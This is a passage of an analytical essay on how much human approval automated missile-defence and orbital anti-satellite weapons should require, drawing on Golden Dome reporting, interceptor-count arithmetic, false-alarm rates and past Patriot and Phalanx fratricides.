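When Guetlein spoke in August, he had not seen the results of the first gate but had heard that every company would advance to the second. By the end of November, the Pentagon had cut SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems from the group writing software to control the network of armed satellites, according to Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. It had also cut Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly Aerospace from the group working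 on how to fire an interceptor from a spacecraft. SpaceX is still competing on hardware. The companies left in the software group will presumably write much of the code that determines when a person has to approve a shot.

Guetlein's doubts are about cost and scale rather than physics. He told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the Pentagon had other options and would not build orbital boost-phase interceptors unless industry could supply enough of them at a reasonable price. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) notes that Trump's order had made the interceptors mandatory. The same article reports that the $1.39 billion requested for "space-based interceptors" in fiscal 2027 would instead pay for work on a satellite communications network. The network might help human control if it could carry an order to call off an interceptor,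 but whether it would is not public.

In September 2026 Guetlein narrowed the programme's initial scope. The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to defend against a "rogue nation" or a "decapitation" strike (a surprise attack on the country's leaders). The second stage would add newer technology by 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the first stage could amount to the present ground-based interceptors in Alaska with a few changes, such as extra Patriot and THAAD batteries (shorter-range ground-based defences). Golden Dome could therefore meet its 2028 date without any operational interceptors in orbit.

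Guetlein puts the cost of the whole programme at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully carried out Trump's order. It put the interceptor network alone at more than $700 billion, a figure that Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă* takes from Bloomberg. Guetlein says outside estimates are for a different system from the one he is building. That may be true, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on his system.

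In July 2025 Congress gave the interceptors $5.6 billion through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the majority party pass spending without the minority's votes. The administration hoped to fund most of Golden Dome the same way in fiscal 2027. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee instead offered $9.4 billion of the $17.5 billion requested, according to the Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*, which opposes the programme. The Republican-led committee warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

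On 23 November the White House asked Congress to include $5 billion for Golden Dome in a stopgap bill, which is needed because government funding expires on 11 December. The White House said that production begun with 2025 funding could not continue without the money (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*). Democrats, who have questioned the cost of the shield and the need for it, take control of Congress in January 2027.

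### Who turns the dial

Guetlein told reporters in August that he wanted operators to be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated". In September, as quoted earlier, he described "100% human-in-the-loop" control in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerates. His reason is that Golden Dome would connect many kinds of sensors and weapons across a continent and have to pick the best weapon for each threat in a fight too fast for people to keep up with.

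Guetlein said that the system can work with "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. Taken literally, this means that no interceptor would launch without a person's approval. He was describing a capability, and he has not published a rule that requires operators to use it.

Gopalaswamy and Dant call his description correct but incomplete. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system would carry out on its own, which it would reject, and how it would handle a track that could be a launch or debris. They regard these as questions of authority as much as engineering. They argue that governments faced similar questions over nuclear weapons and settled them through doctrine and law.

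The president has the clearest authority to change the system's autonomy setting, but may be asleep or in the air. An officer on shift is always available, but would be making a decision with enormous political consequences based on a few minutes of data. The software could raise its own setting when it detects many launches at once, but then a machine would decide when people leave the loop. The most workable arrangement seems to be for a secretary of defence or a regional commander to change the setting as a crisis develops, though this only works if a crisis precedes the attack.

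A surprise attack gives commanders no warning in which to increase automation. If the system requires full human approval in peacetime, it will face such an attack at its slowest setting. The first stage of Golden Dome is meant for this kind of attack, and in a decapitation strike the people authorised to change the setting are among the targets. That stage's ground-based interceptors fire at warheads in midcourse, which gives a crew some minutes to act. A crew using orbital interceptors against missiles in the boost phase would not have that time. Their commanders would have to either accept the slower setting and the resulting gaps in the defence, or keep some automation on in peacetime.

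The level of automation may be harder to lower than to raise. No commander wants to restore human approval the day before an attack, so a setting chosen for a short crisis could last for months. An adversary who learned what triggers the increase in automation could also exploit it, for instance by staging an alarm and then launching something harmless.

Officials and contractors make a reasonable case for intermediate levels of automation, where software does most of the work and people supervise. Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, expects artificial intelligence to sift large amounts of data and present options to decision-makers, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*. She also expects more autonomy to reduce staffing and running costs. A participant in a closed industry meeting told Defense One, for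 *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025), that crews have so far prepared for a dozen or so missiles but might now face hundreds, which software can sort much faster than people.

Dan Wald, who directs artificial intelligence at Booz Allen Hamilton, went further at a public conference that week. He spoke of moving the human from in the loop to on the loop and cutting the crew involved from a dozen people to two, but he also described software that gives "recommendations for intercept". The human is still in the loop if the software recommends a shot and waits, but on the loop if it fires unless somebody objects. In the second case, two people would be watching what a dozen used to check. Wald's remarks fit either arrangement, although the difference matters a great deal for human control.

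Holmes's version assumes a decision-maker with time to choose among the options. Time is scarce in the boost phase, and the best argument for supervised automation is that a supervisor can consider a veto while the interceptor is already flying.

Gopalaswamy and Dant also complain that the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors, but that no award covers the rule connecting them. The software contest that Reuters describes suggests this is somewhat overstated, since someone is being paid to write control software. But nothing public suggests that the contract specifies when a person must decide. Gopalaswamy and Dant want the government to define this "decision layer" separately and hire a neutral integrator for it, so that no single manufacturer owns it. Integration firms would profit from the idea, but it is sensible because an official could then read the engagement rules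 in one place, which is difficult if each company builds its own into its hardware.

### What a human decision costs in interceptors

Simple geometry gives a rough price for waiting. Suppose an interceptor flies at speed *v* and has time *t* before the missile's engines stop. It can then reach a missile up to a distance *vt* away, so the usable interceptors at any moment are those inside a circle of radius *vt* around the missile, with area π(*vt*)². If the constellation covers an area *A* of the globe evenly, keeping one interceptor inside the circle on average takes about

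*N* = *A* / π(*vt*)²

interceptors. The number needed therefore grows with 1/*t*², and halving the flying time quadruples it.

In the earlier example of the Hwasong-18, North Korea's solid-fuel missile, an interceptor launched almost automatically has about 120 seconds to fly. A 30-second decision leaves 90 seconds and multiplies the number of interceptors needed by (120/90)², or about 1.8. A 60-second decision leaves 60 seconds and multiplies the number by 4. The last column of the table also accounts for the time an interceptor takes to reach full speed. It assumes steady acceleration for 40 seconds (an illustrative figure), so the interceptor loses the equivalent of 20 seconds of flight.

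| Decision time | Time left to fly | Interceptors needed, simple rule | Interceptors needed, with acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 120 s | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 15 s | 105 s | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 30 s | 90 s | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 45 s | 75 s | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 60 s | 60 s | 4.0 | 6.3 |

(Both columns are multiples of the constellation needed with no decision time.)

The rule doesn't account for real constellations being denser near their northern and southern limits than over the equator, or for an interceptor having to change altitude as well as travel sideways. If the interceptor flies at 4 kilometres a second and must descend 140 kilometres, the multipliers rise to about 1.9 for a 30-second decision and 5.5 for a minute. A wide launch area lowers the multipliers, because interceptors that cannot reach one missile may reach another. The rule also provides only one interceptor per missile, with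 no spare for a miss. A second shot at every missile would double all the totals without changing the ratios.

In the more detailed model in the American Physical Society's 2025 study, allowing 30 seconds for a decision more than doubles the size of the constellation. The simple rule gives a slightly smaller increase. It at least doubles the constellation only if the interceptor starts with about 102 seconds of useful flight or less. Time lost to acceleration could account for most of the gap, so the two results agree fairly well. Both start from zero decision time, so the 120 seconds in the example is the time left after automated processing, before subtracting any time for a human decision.

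The society's study has a narrower scope than Golden Dome. It considers an attack by one North Korean ICBM, or ten in quick succession, over the next 15 years, and leaves out Russia, China and manoeuvring warheads. Even so, the society expects US defences against ICBMs to remain weak throughout that period. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed when the society published a first edition, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). That dispute is about whether the defence would work, so it hardly affects the ratios in the table, which apply however well the interceptors perform.

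Stein and colleagues, at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, use a 1990 method by Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, two physicists who supported Brilliant Pebbles. They work with "release time", the interval between the missile's launch and the interceptor's, including any human decision. Their slowest case, 45 seconds, comes from a 2003 American Physical Society study, which allowed 30 seconds for a solid-fuel missile to climb high enough for satellites to see it above the clouds, and 15 more to characterize it. Their fastest case, 15 seconds, assumes a breakthrough in sensors and a highly automated command system, and they say it leaves "functionally no decision time".

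A recent Congressional Budget Office report does not give a release time, but Stein and colleagues infer from their own modelling that it used roughly 15 seconds. If they are right, and if the figure of more than $700 billion rests on the same assumption, that figure is the price of a defence with no human decision in it. By the simple rule, lengthening the release time from 15 to 45 seconds would require about 1.5 times as many interceptors against a Russian Topol missile, which burns for 186 seconds. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so the Pentagon would have to replace a fifth of them, including the extra interceptors, every year.

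An opponent can make it harder to allow time for a human decision by building missiles that burn out faster. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin suggested that the Soviet Union could build a solid-fuel missile that burned for only 100 seconds, if it accepted a smaller payload. An interceptor released 45 seconds after such a missile's launch would have 55 seconds to reach it. Allowing another 30 seconds for a human decision would leave the interceptor 25 seconds and make the required constellation almost five times as large, even before accounting for the time it needs to accelerate. A rival could therefore use faster-burning missiles to pressure the United States into removing people from the decision to intercept.

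### Assigning interceptors when hundreds of missiles rise

Russia has about 330 ICBMs and China about 460, according to estimates the Atlantic Council cites. If either launched a large part of its force at once, several interceptors could reach each missile and each interceptor would have several possible targets, so software would have to assign targets within seconds.

Suppose there are two missiles and two interceptors. Interceptor A can reach both missiles, but B can reach only the first. If each interceptor targets the nearest missile, both may go after the first and leave the second alone. If each shot has a 50% chance of hitting, that stops 0.75 missiles on average, while sending A to the second missile and B to the first stops 1.0. To find the better plan, the software has to consider what every other interceptor could do when it assigns each one.

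In the general problem, each missile *j* would cause damage *V*ⱼ if it got through, and interceptor *i* has a probability *p*ᵢⱼ of hitting it. If the shots are independent, the missile's probability of surviving is the product of (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ) over all the interceptors sent at it. The software tries to minimize the sum of *V*ⱼ times that probability over all the missiles. If each of 200 interceptors can be sent at any one of 100 missiles or held back, there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. No computer can try them all, so programs look for a good plan that they can find quickly. The problem also changes during the calculation, as more missiles take off and interceptors move in and out of range.

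People could not usefully approve these shots one by one. If twelve officers shared 200 missiles, each would have about 17, and at five seconds per missile they would need about 85 seconds, most of the available flight time. Their decisions would also interfere with one another. When one officer refuses a shot, an interceptor becomes free, and its best use may be against a target that another officer has just approved for a different interceptor.

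The values *V*ⱼ in this calculation represent the priorities that people set in advance. They are hard to choose for the boost phase, because the defence cannot yet tell which city a missile is heading for. Commanders could instead rank missiles by type or launch site, for example by giving priority to a large missile that carries ten warheads. Ranking by destination would have to wait until the midcourse phase.

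For an attack on this scale, Gopalaswamy and Dant are surely right to rule out a human decision on each shot. But a mass launch is also the easiest case to identify, because two hundred rockets leaving missile fields within minutes are very unlikely to be carrying satellites. A person could make one decision to open fire on the whole attack, and the software could then assign the shots. Assigning interceptors to a single rocket is simple, but people may not know what the rocket is. The need to assign hundreds of interceptors quickly is therefore a poor reason for firing automatically at one rocket.

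### When the rocket is carrying a satellite

Some satellite launchers are ICBMs with a different payload. Russia built its Dnepr launcher from the first two stages of the SS-18 missile and launched it from the same silos, and it based its START-1 launcher on the Topol missile. In the first minute of flight, such rockets may look the same to an infrared sensor as the missiles they come from. Stein and colleagues warn that a 15-second release time could lead the system to intercept peaceful space launches and to attempt to intercept small research rockets and other false signals.

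If an interceptor hit a satellite launcher during its boost phase, the satellite would not reach orbit and the wreckage would fall along the flight path, possibly on a third country. An interceptor could also hit a crewed rocket. The launching government would know within seconds that its rocket had failed, and might soon learn from its radars that something had struck it. It would then have to decide whether the United States had made a mistake or had started to disable its missile force. In calm times, an American apology might be enough. During a crisis, which is when Guetlein's dial would be turned up, a nuclear-armed government would have much more reason to assume the strike was deliberate.

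The chance of such an accident depends on how often rockets fly and how good the software is. Nobody has launched a nuclear attack with ICBMs, so every long-range rocket that a space-based defence could have detected was a test, a space launch or something similar. If 100 civilian rockets a year passed through the defended regions and the software mistook one in a thousand for an attack, a defence left on automatic all year would fire at a civilian rocket about once a decade. If commanders switched to automatic for only four weeks a year, the interval would grow to about 130 years. This is an argument for Guetlein's approach, although the error rate might rise in a crisis if operators lowered their thresholds, and a mistake would do the most harm then.

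The software could also hold fire on launches that a government has announced. That would prevent many errors, but an attacker could announce a satellite launch and launch a warhead instead. A person with a minute or so to check the announcement against the trajectory and the political situation might detect the deception.

A large constellation could often wait that minute and still have an interceptor within reach. Civilian rockets usually launch one at a time, and a constellation built to meet ten missiles at once has about ten interceptors within reach of a single rocket. After a 60-second wait, an average of 2.5 remain in reach under the simple rule and 1.6 under the version with acceleration. Commanders could therefore require a person's approval whenever only one or two rockets are in the air, whatever the dial setting, and lose little protection against a lone missile. Coverage would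 still have some gaps that these averages don't show, and a late shot leaves no time for a second one.

A small constellation has no such reserve. If it keeps only one interceptor in reach, it can respond at most about a quarter of the time after a 60-second wait. The first interceptors the United States deployed would probably form such a constellation, so their operators would have the strongest reason to let them fire automatically when they had the least experience with them.

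## Armed satellites that protect other satellites

Golden Dome's interceptors are still prototypes, but the United States says it already has weapons of an undisclosed kind in orbit. Troy Meink, the civilian head of the US Air Force and Space Force, announced this on 14 September 2026. *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (Smith, 2026) reports that no public official had done so before.

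The time people have to respond to an attack on a satellite is very different from the time they have to stop a missile. A boost-phase missile defence has to act within about two minutes, while an attack on a satellite may take more than an hour or give no warning at all. The signal delay between a satellite and the ground matters very little, although some people cite it as the reason for automation.

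### What Meink disclosed

Meink told a conference near Washington that the United States has "on-orbit space control weapons" that can defend the "joint force" if an adversary acts against it. He called the wording "very well thought out". *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he declined to name the type of weapon or say whether it had been tested, and did not give the number in orbit or the launch dates. He argued that details would defeat the purpose of deterrence.

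Meink also did not mention which orbit the weapons are in or how much they can do without human control. Aviation Week's *U.S. Puts Its Orbital Weapons On The Record* calls them "coorbital", although the word is not in Meink's statement. The term refers to spacecraft that share or match a target's orbit and can approach it slowly.

According to Hindustan Times' *US says it has weapons in orbit*, a Space Force spokesperson told ABC News that combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run US military operations, would direct the weapons' use in both attack and defence. So people are in charge of the weapons, but it is still unclear whether a person approves each use, since a command could instead rely on advance authorization.

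The weapons may be meant to protect ships and troops rather than satellites. "Joint force" is the Pentagon's term for the US services operating together, including the ships and troops that enemy satellites help to target. Kari Bingen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in May that commanders would never let enemy aircraft fly over their forces unchallenged, and that they are starting to see such satellites the same way. A weapon that disabled a reconnaissance satellite before it passed over a fleet would fit Meink's words. Operators can usually predict the pass hours ahead, so using the weapon would not require a split-second decision.

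Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a US non-profit that publishes an annual survey of weapons against satellites, guesses that Meink meant space-based jammers, because they create no debris. She says that Russia and China have them and assumes that the United States does too. Kommersant's *В Кремле выступили против размещения вооружений в космосе* makes the same guess for the same reason. The guess is reasonable, since the United States has pledged not to carry out anti-satellite tests that create debris and already operates three acknowledged jamming systems on the ground. If Samson is right, the case for automation is weak, because a crew can plan most jamming in advance and switch it off if it was a mistake.

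China urged the United States to stop its military build-up in space. A reporter also asked whether China had deployed such weapons itself, but the foreign ministry's answer, as Global Times (2026) prints it, does not address that. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military analyst, told the newspaper that other countries might be forced to respond. According to Military Times' *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua had warned a week earlier of a "security dilemma" in which American weapons would lead other countries to strengthen their own, which Washington would then regard as new threats.

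Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that space should be free of all weapons. Russia's Foreign Ministry said that Washington had ignored the possible consequences of a conflict in space, according to The Straits Times' *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences* (2026). On the day of Meink's speech, Samson had predicted that China and Russia would use it either to portray the United States as the offender or to justify their own offensive programmes.

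### Satellites that already approach each other

General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said in April 2026 that Russia was fielding operational anti-satellite weapons in orbit. Ars Technica's *US Space Command* (2026) concludes that he almost certainly meant Nivelir, a programme with four satellites that have shadowed American spy satellites in low orbit. Nivelir satellites have released smaller craft, at least one of which has ejected an object at high speed. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists deployments of probable orbital anti-satellite prototypes in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025, the last four into orbits matching those of US national security satellites.

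These claims come from a rival military, but outsiders can check some of them by tracking the satellites' orbits. The Space Review reports that two of the satellites, Kosmos-2558 and Kosmos-2576, manoeuvred regularly to keep their orbits aligned with those of USA 326 and USA 314. That takes fuel and deliberate effort, but it does not show that Russia meant to attack, because a satellite meant only to photograph the American ones would need the same orbits. The high-speed releases are better evidence, and the Secure World Foundation takes them as a sign that some of Russia's close approaches are related to weapons.

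China and the United States make close approaches too. Samson and Brett (2026) report in *The Counterspace Surge* that the Chinese satellites SJ-21 and SJ-25 docked and undocked in the second half of 2025. They probably also transferred fuel, which would be a first, though China has said nothing about it. American GSSAP surveillance satellites closely approached three Chinese satellites, TJS-15, TJS-16 and TJS-17. France, Germany, India and Japan have expressed interest in "bodyguard" satellites or started programmes to build them. These would stay near a valuable satellite and respond to threats against it.

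There is no public evidence that any of these craft has attacked without a human order. Governments have used only non-destructive weapons against satellites in active conflicts, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*. But the ability to approach and seize a satellite automatically has existed since 2007, when one spacecraft captured another with a robotic arm, without a person guiding it, in Orbital Express, an experiment by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It is not publicly known whether any government has since allowed such a craft to attack on its own.

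### The signal-delay argument

The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes a hypothetical American early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit that has seconds to escape an approaching craft. It concludes that a "massive light-time delay" between the satellite and its command centre makes autonomy "an absolute physical necessity", but does not say how long the delay is.

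A signal travelling at the speed of light takes 0.12 seconds to cover the 36,000 kilometres to geostationary orbit. A warning to the ground and a command back therefore take 0.24 seconds, roughly as long as a person needs to press a button after seeing a light. For a satellite in low orbit passing over a ground station, the delay is a few thousandths of a second. The argument that signals are too slow for human control from the ground would hold at Mars, where a signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive.

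An object moving at 10 kilometres a second covers 2.4 kilometres during a delay of 0.24 seconds, so an onboard computer has to do the final guidance in a fast collision. A person can still decide whether to attack. The Soviet Union's Cold War interceptor satellite, Istrebitel Sputnik, was ground-controlled, according to FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026).

Most of the time in the essay's scenario passes while an operator notices the threat, works out its path and gets approval from superiors. Training and clear delegation can shorten all of these steps. The essay's stronger criticism is that the Space Force's main doctrine document, issued in April 2025, does not set out who holds authority over autonomous spacecraft. Even with an hour to spare, a crew can fail to act if nobody knows who may give the order, as the officers at Langley found with the drones.

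Sensing is a more serious limit than the speed of light. A radar can track a satellite in low orbit only while the satellite is above the horizon, and a telescope needs a dark, clear sky. A small object released from a larger craft may go unnoticed for hours. Sensors on the threatened satellite would help, but many satellites carry instruments that point only at the Earth.

The operators also need a link to the satellite. A satellite at a height of 500 kilometres circles the Earth in about 95 minutes, and a single ground station can reach it for less than 12 of those minutes, while it is above the station's horizon. More stations or relay satellites can provide contact during the rest of the orbit, so the obstacle is mainly their cost. A geostationary satellite is always in view of its ground station.

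The essay's best argument is that an enemy can also jam the link, and a satellite that cannot receive orders has to follow whatever rule it already has. But that rule need not allow it to shoot. If losing contact automatically allowed a satellite to fire, an enemy could trigger that permission by jamming the link, and a broken antenna could trigger it by accident. A safer rule would let the satellite move out of the way but keep its weapons locked, although the owner would sometimes lose a satellite that a counterattack might have saved.

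### Three attacks and the time they leave

The time available depends on how far away the threat is when somebody first detects it and how fast it approaches.

| Threat | Time until it takes effect | What a person can decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-orbital craft 50 km away, closing at 10 m/s | 5,000 s, or about 83 minutes | Whether to move, warn the owner or attack |
| Object first seen 1,000 km away, closing at 10 km/s | 100 s | At most, a yes or no prepared in advance |
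| Laser or jammer | None | Nothing beforehand, but the response afterwards |

The co-orbital craft leaves 83 minutes for a human decision, enough for a duty officer to check the track with a second sensor, wake a commander and perhaps contact the other government. The satellite can also escape using little fuel. In low orbit, an early change in speed of half a metre a second along its path would put it more than eight kilometres from where it would otherwise have been. The pursuer could follow, but the defenders would see it change course, which would help them judge its intent.

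Operators may have less than those 83 minutes to respond, for two reasons. A low satellite that relies on one ground station may be out of contact for about that long, so its operators could miss the whole approach. The craft could also speed up near the end. It would take more than eight minutes to cover the last 5 kilometres at its original speed, but only 50 seconds at 100 metres a second. The commander should therefore use the slow part of the approach to decide what the satellite may do if the craft accelerates.

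In the second example, the 100 seconds start when the defender first sees the object. Operators usually know days ahead that a tracked satellite or piece of debris will pass close by, so they would have this little time only if the object had changed course late or nobody had been tracking it. They would normally have some minutes' warning of a missile fired from the ground, because infrared satellites would detect its launch.

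If software needs 45 seconds to detect and track the object, as in the earlier example of a missile launch, 55 seconds remain to decide and respond. An officer already at a console, with authority to act, could approve or stop a response. There would be no time to call a minister or a foreign government.

Even a short delay greatly reduces how far a satellite can move out of an object's path. A satellite that accelerates steadily at *a* metres per second squared moves ½*at*² metres in *t* seconds. A one-tonne satellite with a 20-newton thruster accelerates at 0.02 metres per second squared, so it moves 100 metres in 100 seconds. If it spends the first 60 of those seconds waiting for a person to respond, it moves 16 metres. Moving 100 metres might be enough to avoid an object that cannot steer, but after 16 metres the satellite's solar panels might still be in the way. This is a good reason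 to let software start the engine immediately.

Nobody has time to react to a laser or jammer before it takes effect, because its beam crosses 1,000 kilometres in about three thousandths of a second and the satellite can't detect the attack until the beam arrives. Software may have to close a shutter at once to save a camera, or switch a radio to another frequency. Attacking the source is less urgent. A quick counterattack won't restore a sensor that the beam has already destroyed. The effect of jamming or dazzling usually ends when the beam does, so a person can take minutes to establish who is responsible. Stopping the source quickly matters more when a laser does more damage the longer it shines, but closing a shutter or turning the satellite away from the beam would often help there too.

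### Moving away and shooting back

The Space Review essay describes an early-warning satellite that can either make "an evasion maneuver or deploy defensive countermeasures". It treats both as examples of the same need for autonomy, but they require very different knowledge. A satellite needs to know only that something is on course to hit it or come too close in order to move away, while its owner needs to know whose object it is and what it is doing there to justify shooting back.

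A mistaken evasion wastes fuel and perhaps interrupts service for some minutes, while a mistaken counterattack could destroy another country's satellite, scatter debris and start a war. SpaceX's Starlink satellites already avoid debris automatically. Their thousands of routine manoeuvres give engineers a chance to find errors in the software, but nobody has comparable experience with automatic counterattacks in orbit.

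Automatic evasion still needs limits. A geostationary satellite typically carries enough fuel for many years of small corrections, which total about 50 metres a second per year. If each escape uses 1 metre a second, 50 false approaches by an opponent could shorten the satellite's life by a year. An early-warning satellite might also lose its view of missile fields while it moved, which could be the opponent's aim. A person with 83 minutes to decide might prefer to keep the satellite where it is and watch.

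Jamming an approaching craft's sensors falls in between. It creates no debris and the operator can stop it, but it is still an engagement because it may prevent the craft from doing its task. Jamming may also increase the danger, since a craft that was meant to stop at a safe distance could come too close if it can no longer measure its distance from the satellite.

Automatic counterattack is easiest to justify against a guided object arriving at 10 kilometres a second. The target cannot outmanoeuvre it, and the target's operators have no time to find out why it is coming. Firing only at that object, in the last minute before impact, could be justifiable even if the object had malfunctioned, because the object would destroy the satellite either way. A very late hit might not help much, however, since the fragments would keep moving in roughly the same direction. The argument does not extend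 to the craft that released the object or to its owner's other satellites. They will still be in orbit an hour later, so a person can decide what to do about them.

### Why intent is hard to read

An unknown craft approaching a satellite at 10 metres a second may be there to photograph or attack it. The craft may also have malfunctioned, or be on its way to repair or refuel another satellite nearby. The Secure World Foundation notes that the capabilities a co-orbital weapon needs are also used for inspection, repair and refuelling. Owners describe their craft in terms that fit several of these purposes. The Space Review's *The successful development of Russia’s counterspace activities in LEO and GEO* argues that Russia developed Nivelir as a weapon while describing it as a system for observing activity in space.

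The defender can learn little about a craft's intent during much of the 83-minute approach, because an inspector and an attacker can follow the same path until the inspector brakes. A craft moving at speed *v* that can slow down at *a* metres per second squared needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. At 10 metres a second, with braking of 0.05 metres per second squared, that is 1 kilometre. An inspector that means to stop right beside the satellite need not start braking until it is that close. From the same point, an attacker that does not brake would hit the satellite in 100 seconds. After watching the craft for more than 80 minutes, the defender would have perhaps less than two minutes to act on the clearest evidence of its purpose.

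A longer stopping distance can restore some of that time. If the defender expects visiting craft to stop 5 kilometres away, one with the same brakes has to begin slowing at 6 kilometres. If it doesn't slow down there, it will still take ten minutes to reach the satellite. Governments would have to agree on such a distance in advance, or at least announce it.

A malfunction can look hostile too. A craft with a stuck thruster may keep accelerating towards a satellite, and one with a dead radio cannot reply to anyone, including its own operators. The Secure World Foundation warns that if a satellite suddenly fails during a crisis, its owner could mistake a natural event or an onboard fault for the start of an armed attack. An automatic system programmed to respond to the loss of a satellite would then start the fighting by itself.

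Close approaches are common, and harmless ones would cause most of the alarms. *RPO Activities* (Samson, 2026) reports that Chinese, Russian and American satellites regularly approach other countries' satellites without coordination. Suppose that one approach in a thousand is an attack, and that the software recognizes 99 per cent of attacks but mistakes 1 per cent of harmless approaches for attacks. In 1,000 approaches, it would raise about 11 alarms, about 10 of them false. These rates are invented, and real attacks may be much rarer, which would make the proportion of false alarms even higher.

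A person would also make mistakes with this evidence. But, as with a rocket launch, a person could consider outside facts, such as an announced repair mission or a harmless approach by the same craft a month earlier. Engineers could give software some of these facts, but would have to anticipate which ones might matter.

### How two automatic systems could provoke each other

Suppose country A keeps a bodyguard satellite near its early-warning satellite, programmed to block any craft that comes within 50 kilometres. Country B has an inspection craft programmed to jam the sensors of anything that comes within 20 kilometres of it. The inspection craft drifts inside A's 50-kilometre limit, so the bodyguard moves to block it. B's software detects a foreign craft approaching and starts jamming once the two are 20 kilometres apart. The bodyguard then fires, because A has programmed it to treat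 jamming as the start of an attack.

Neither government decided to attack, and each could describe its rules as defensive. These rules are made up, and no exchange of this kind is publicly known. If the two craft start 50 kilometres apart and close at 10 metres a second, the jamming starts after 50 minutes. People on both sides can step in during that time if they are watching and realize that the rules are leading to an attack. Once the jamming starts, the bodyguard could fire in under a second.

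The outcome depends largely on how each system responds to an apparent threat. If two satellites only move away from danger, they will end up farther apart and the encounter will probably end. A satellite that blocks, jams or shoots gives the other side more reason to react, and if the other side is also automatic, it may react before anyone has reviewed the first event. Xinhua's "security dilemma" follows the same pattern over years, as each government builds weapons in response to the other's, but governments can reconsider between steps.

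Secrecy makes such an encounter more likely. Meink withheld details of the American weapons for deterrence, but if any of the weapons can act on their own, Chinese and Russian operators do not know what behaviour would trigger them. Publishing the conditions would help other countries avoid triggering the weapons by accident, but it would also show an opponent how close it could come or how to provoke a response on purpose. If a person has to approve every shot, the United States can keep more of those conditions secret at less risk, because an accidental alarm would not lead to an attack without that approval.

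## Errors by automated defences, warning systems and their operators

No defence in orbit has been used in combat, so judgements about how one would fail must rest on weapons and warning systems on Earth. Automated air defences have shot down friendly aircraft, and missile-warning networks have given false alarms of nuclear attack. People had a part in nearly all of these errors. Air-defence crews, who often had only a minute or two, tended to accept what their equipment showed or to misread it. Officers at warning centres usually had more time and found a reason to doubt the alarm.

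### How Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx divide the work

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks whatever flies nearby, and its computers sort the tracks into aircraft, ballistic missiles and other types. For identification friend or foe (IFF), it also sends coded signals that friendly aircraft should answer. The crew sees the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In semi-automatic mode, an operator approves each shot. In automatic mode, Patriot fires at tracks that meet preset conditions unless somebody stops it.

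Aegis connects the radars and weapons of US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Crews use it to watch the airspace and control the ship's weapons (American Homefront Project, 2025). A captain can insist on approving every shot, or can authorize shots in advance by activating stored rules that let Aegis engage any track with a certain speed, height and heading.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so the crew's main decision is whether to switch the gun to automatic. Once switched, the gun searches for targets, selects one, fires and checks the result by itself. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, set to automatic, fired at radar decoys launched by the battleship USS Missouri and hit the Missouri with a few rounds.

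The Phalanx gun needs very little information about its target because almost anything flying straight at a warship at high speed is dangerous. A rocket rising from a launch site may be harmless, so Phalanx's decades of service are weak evidence that automatic fire would be safe in orbit. The Patriot missile system is a better comparison because it has to distinguish between types of objects.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

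During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory. Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Tornado's two crew members and the F/A-18's pilot died. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the Navy pilot as killed "upon approval to fire". If that is right, a person approved that shot.

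The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon on technology, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles because it probably stopped all nine. The board could not establish the exact causes of the two shootdowns but identified several weaknesses. The IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

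That procedure would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were only nine missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, a ratio the board gives as 4,000 friendly to 1 enemy. With 60 batteries operating, there were potentially millions of occasions when a battery could observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce both shootdowns. An orbital defence would monitor far fewer objects, but nearly all of them would also be harmless.

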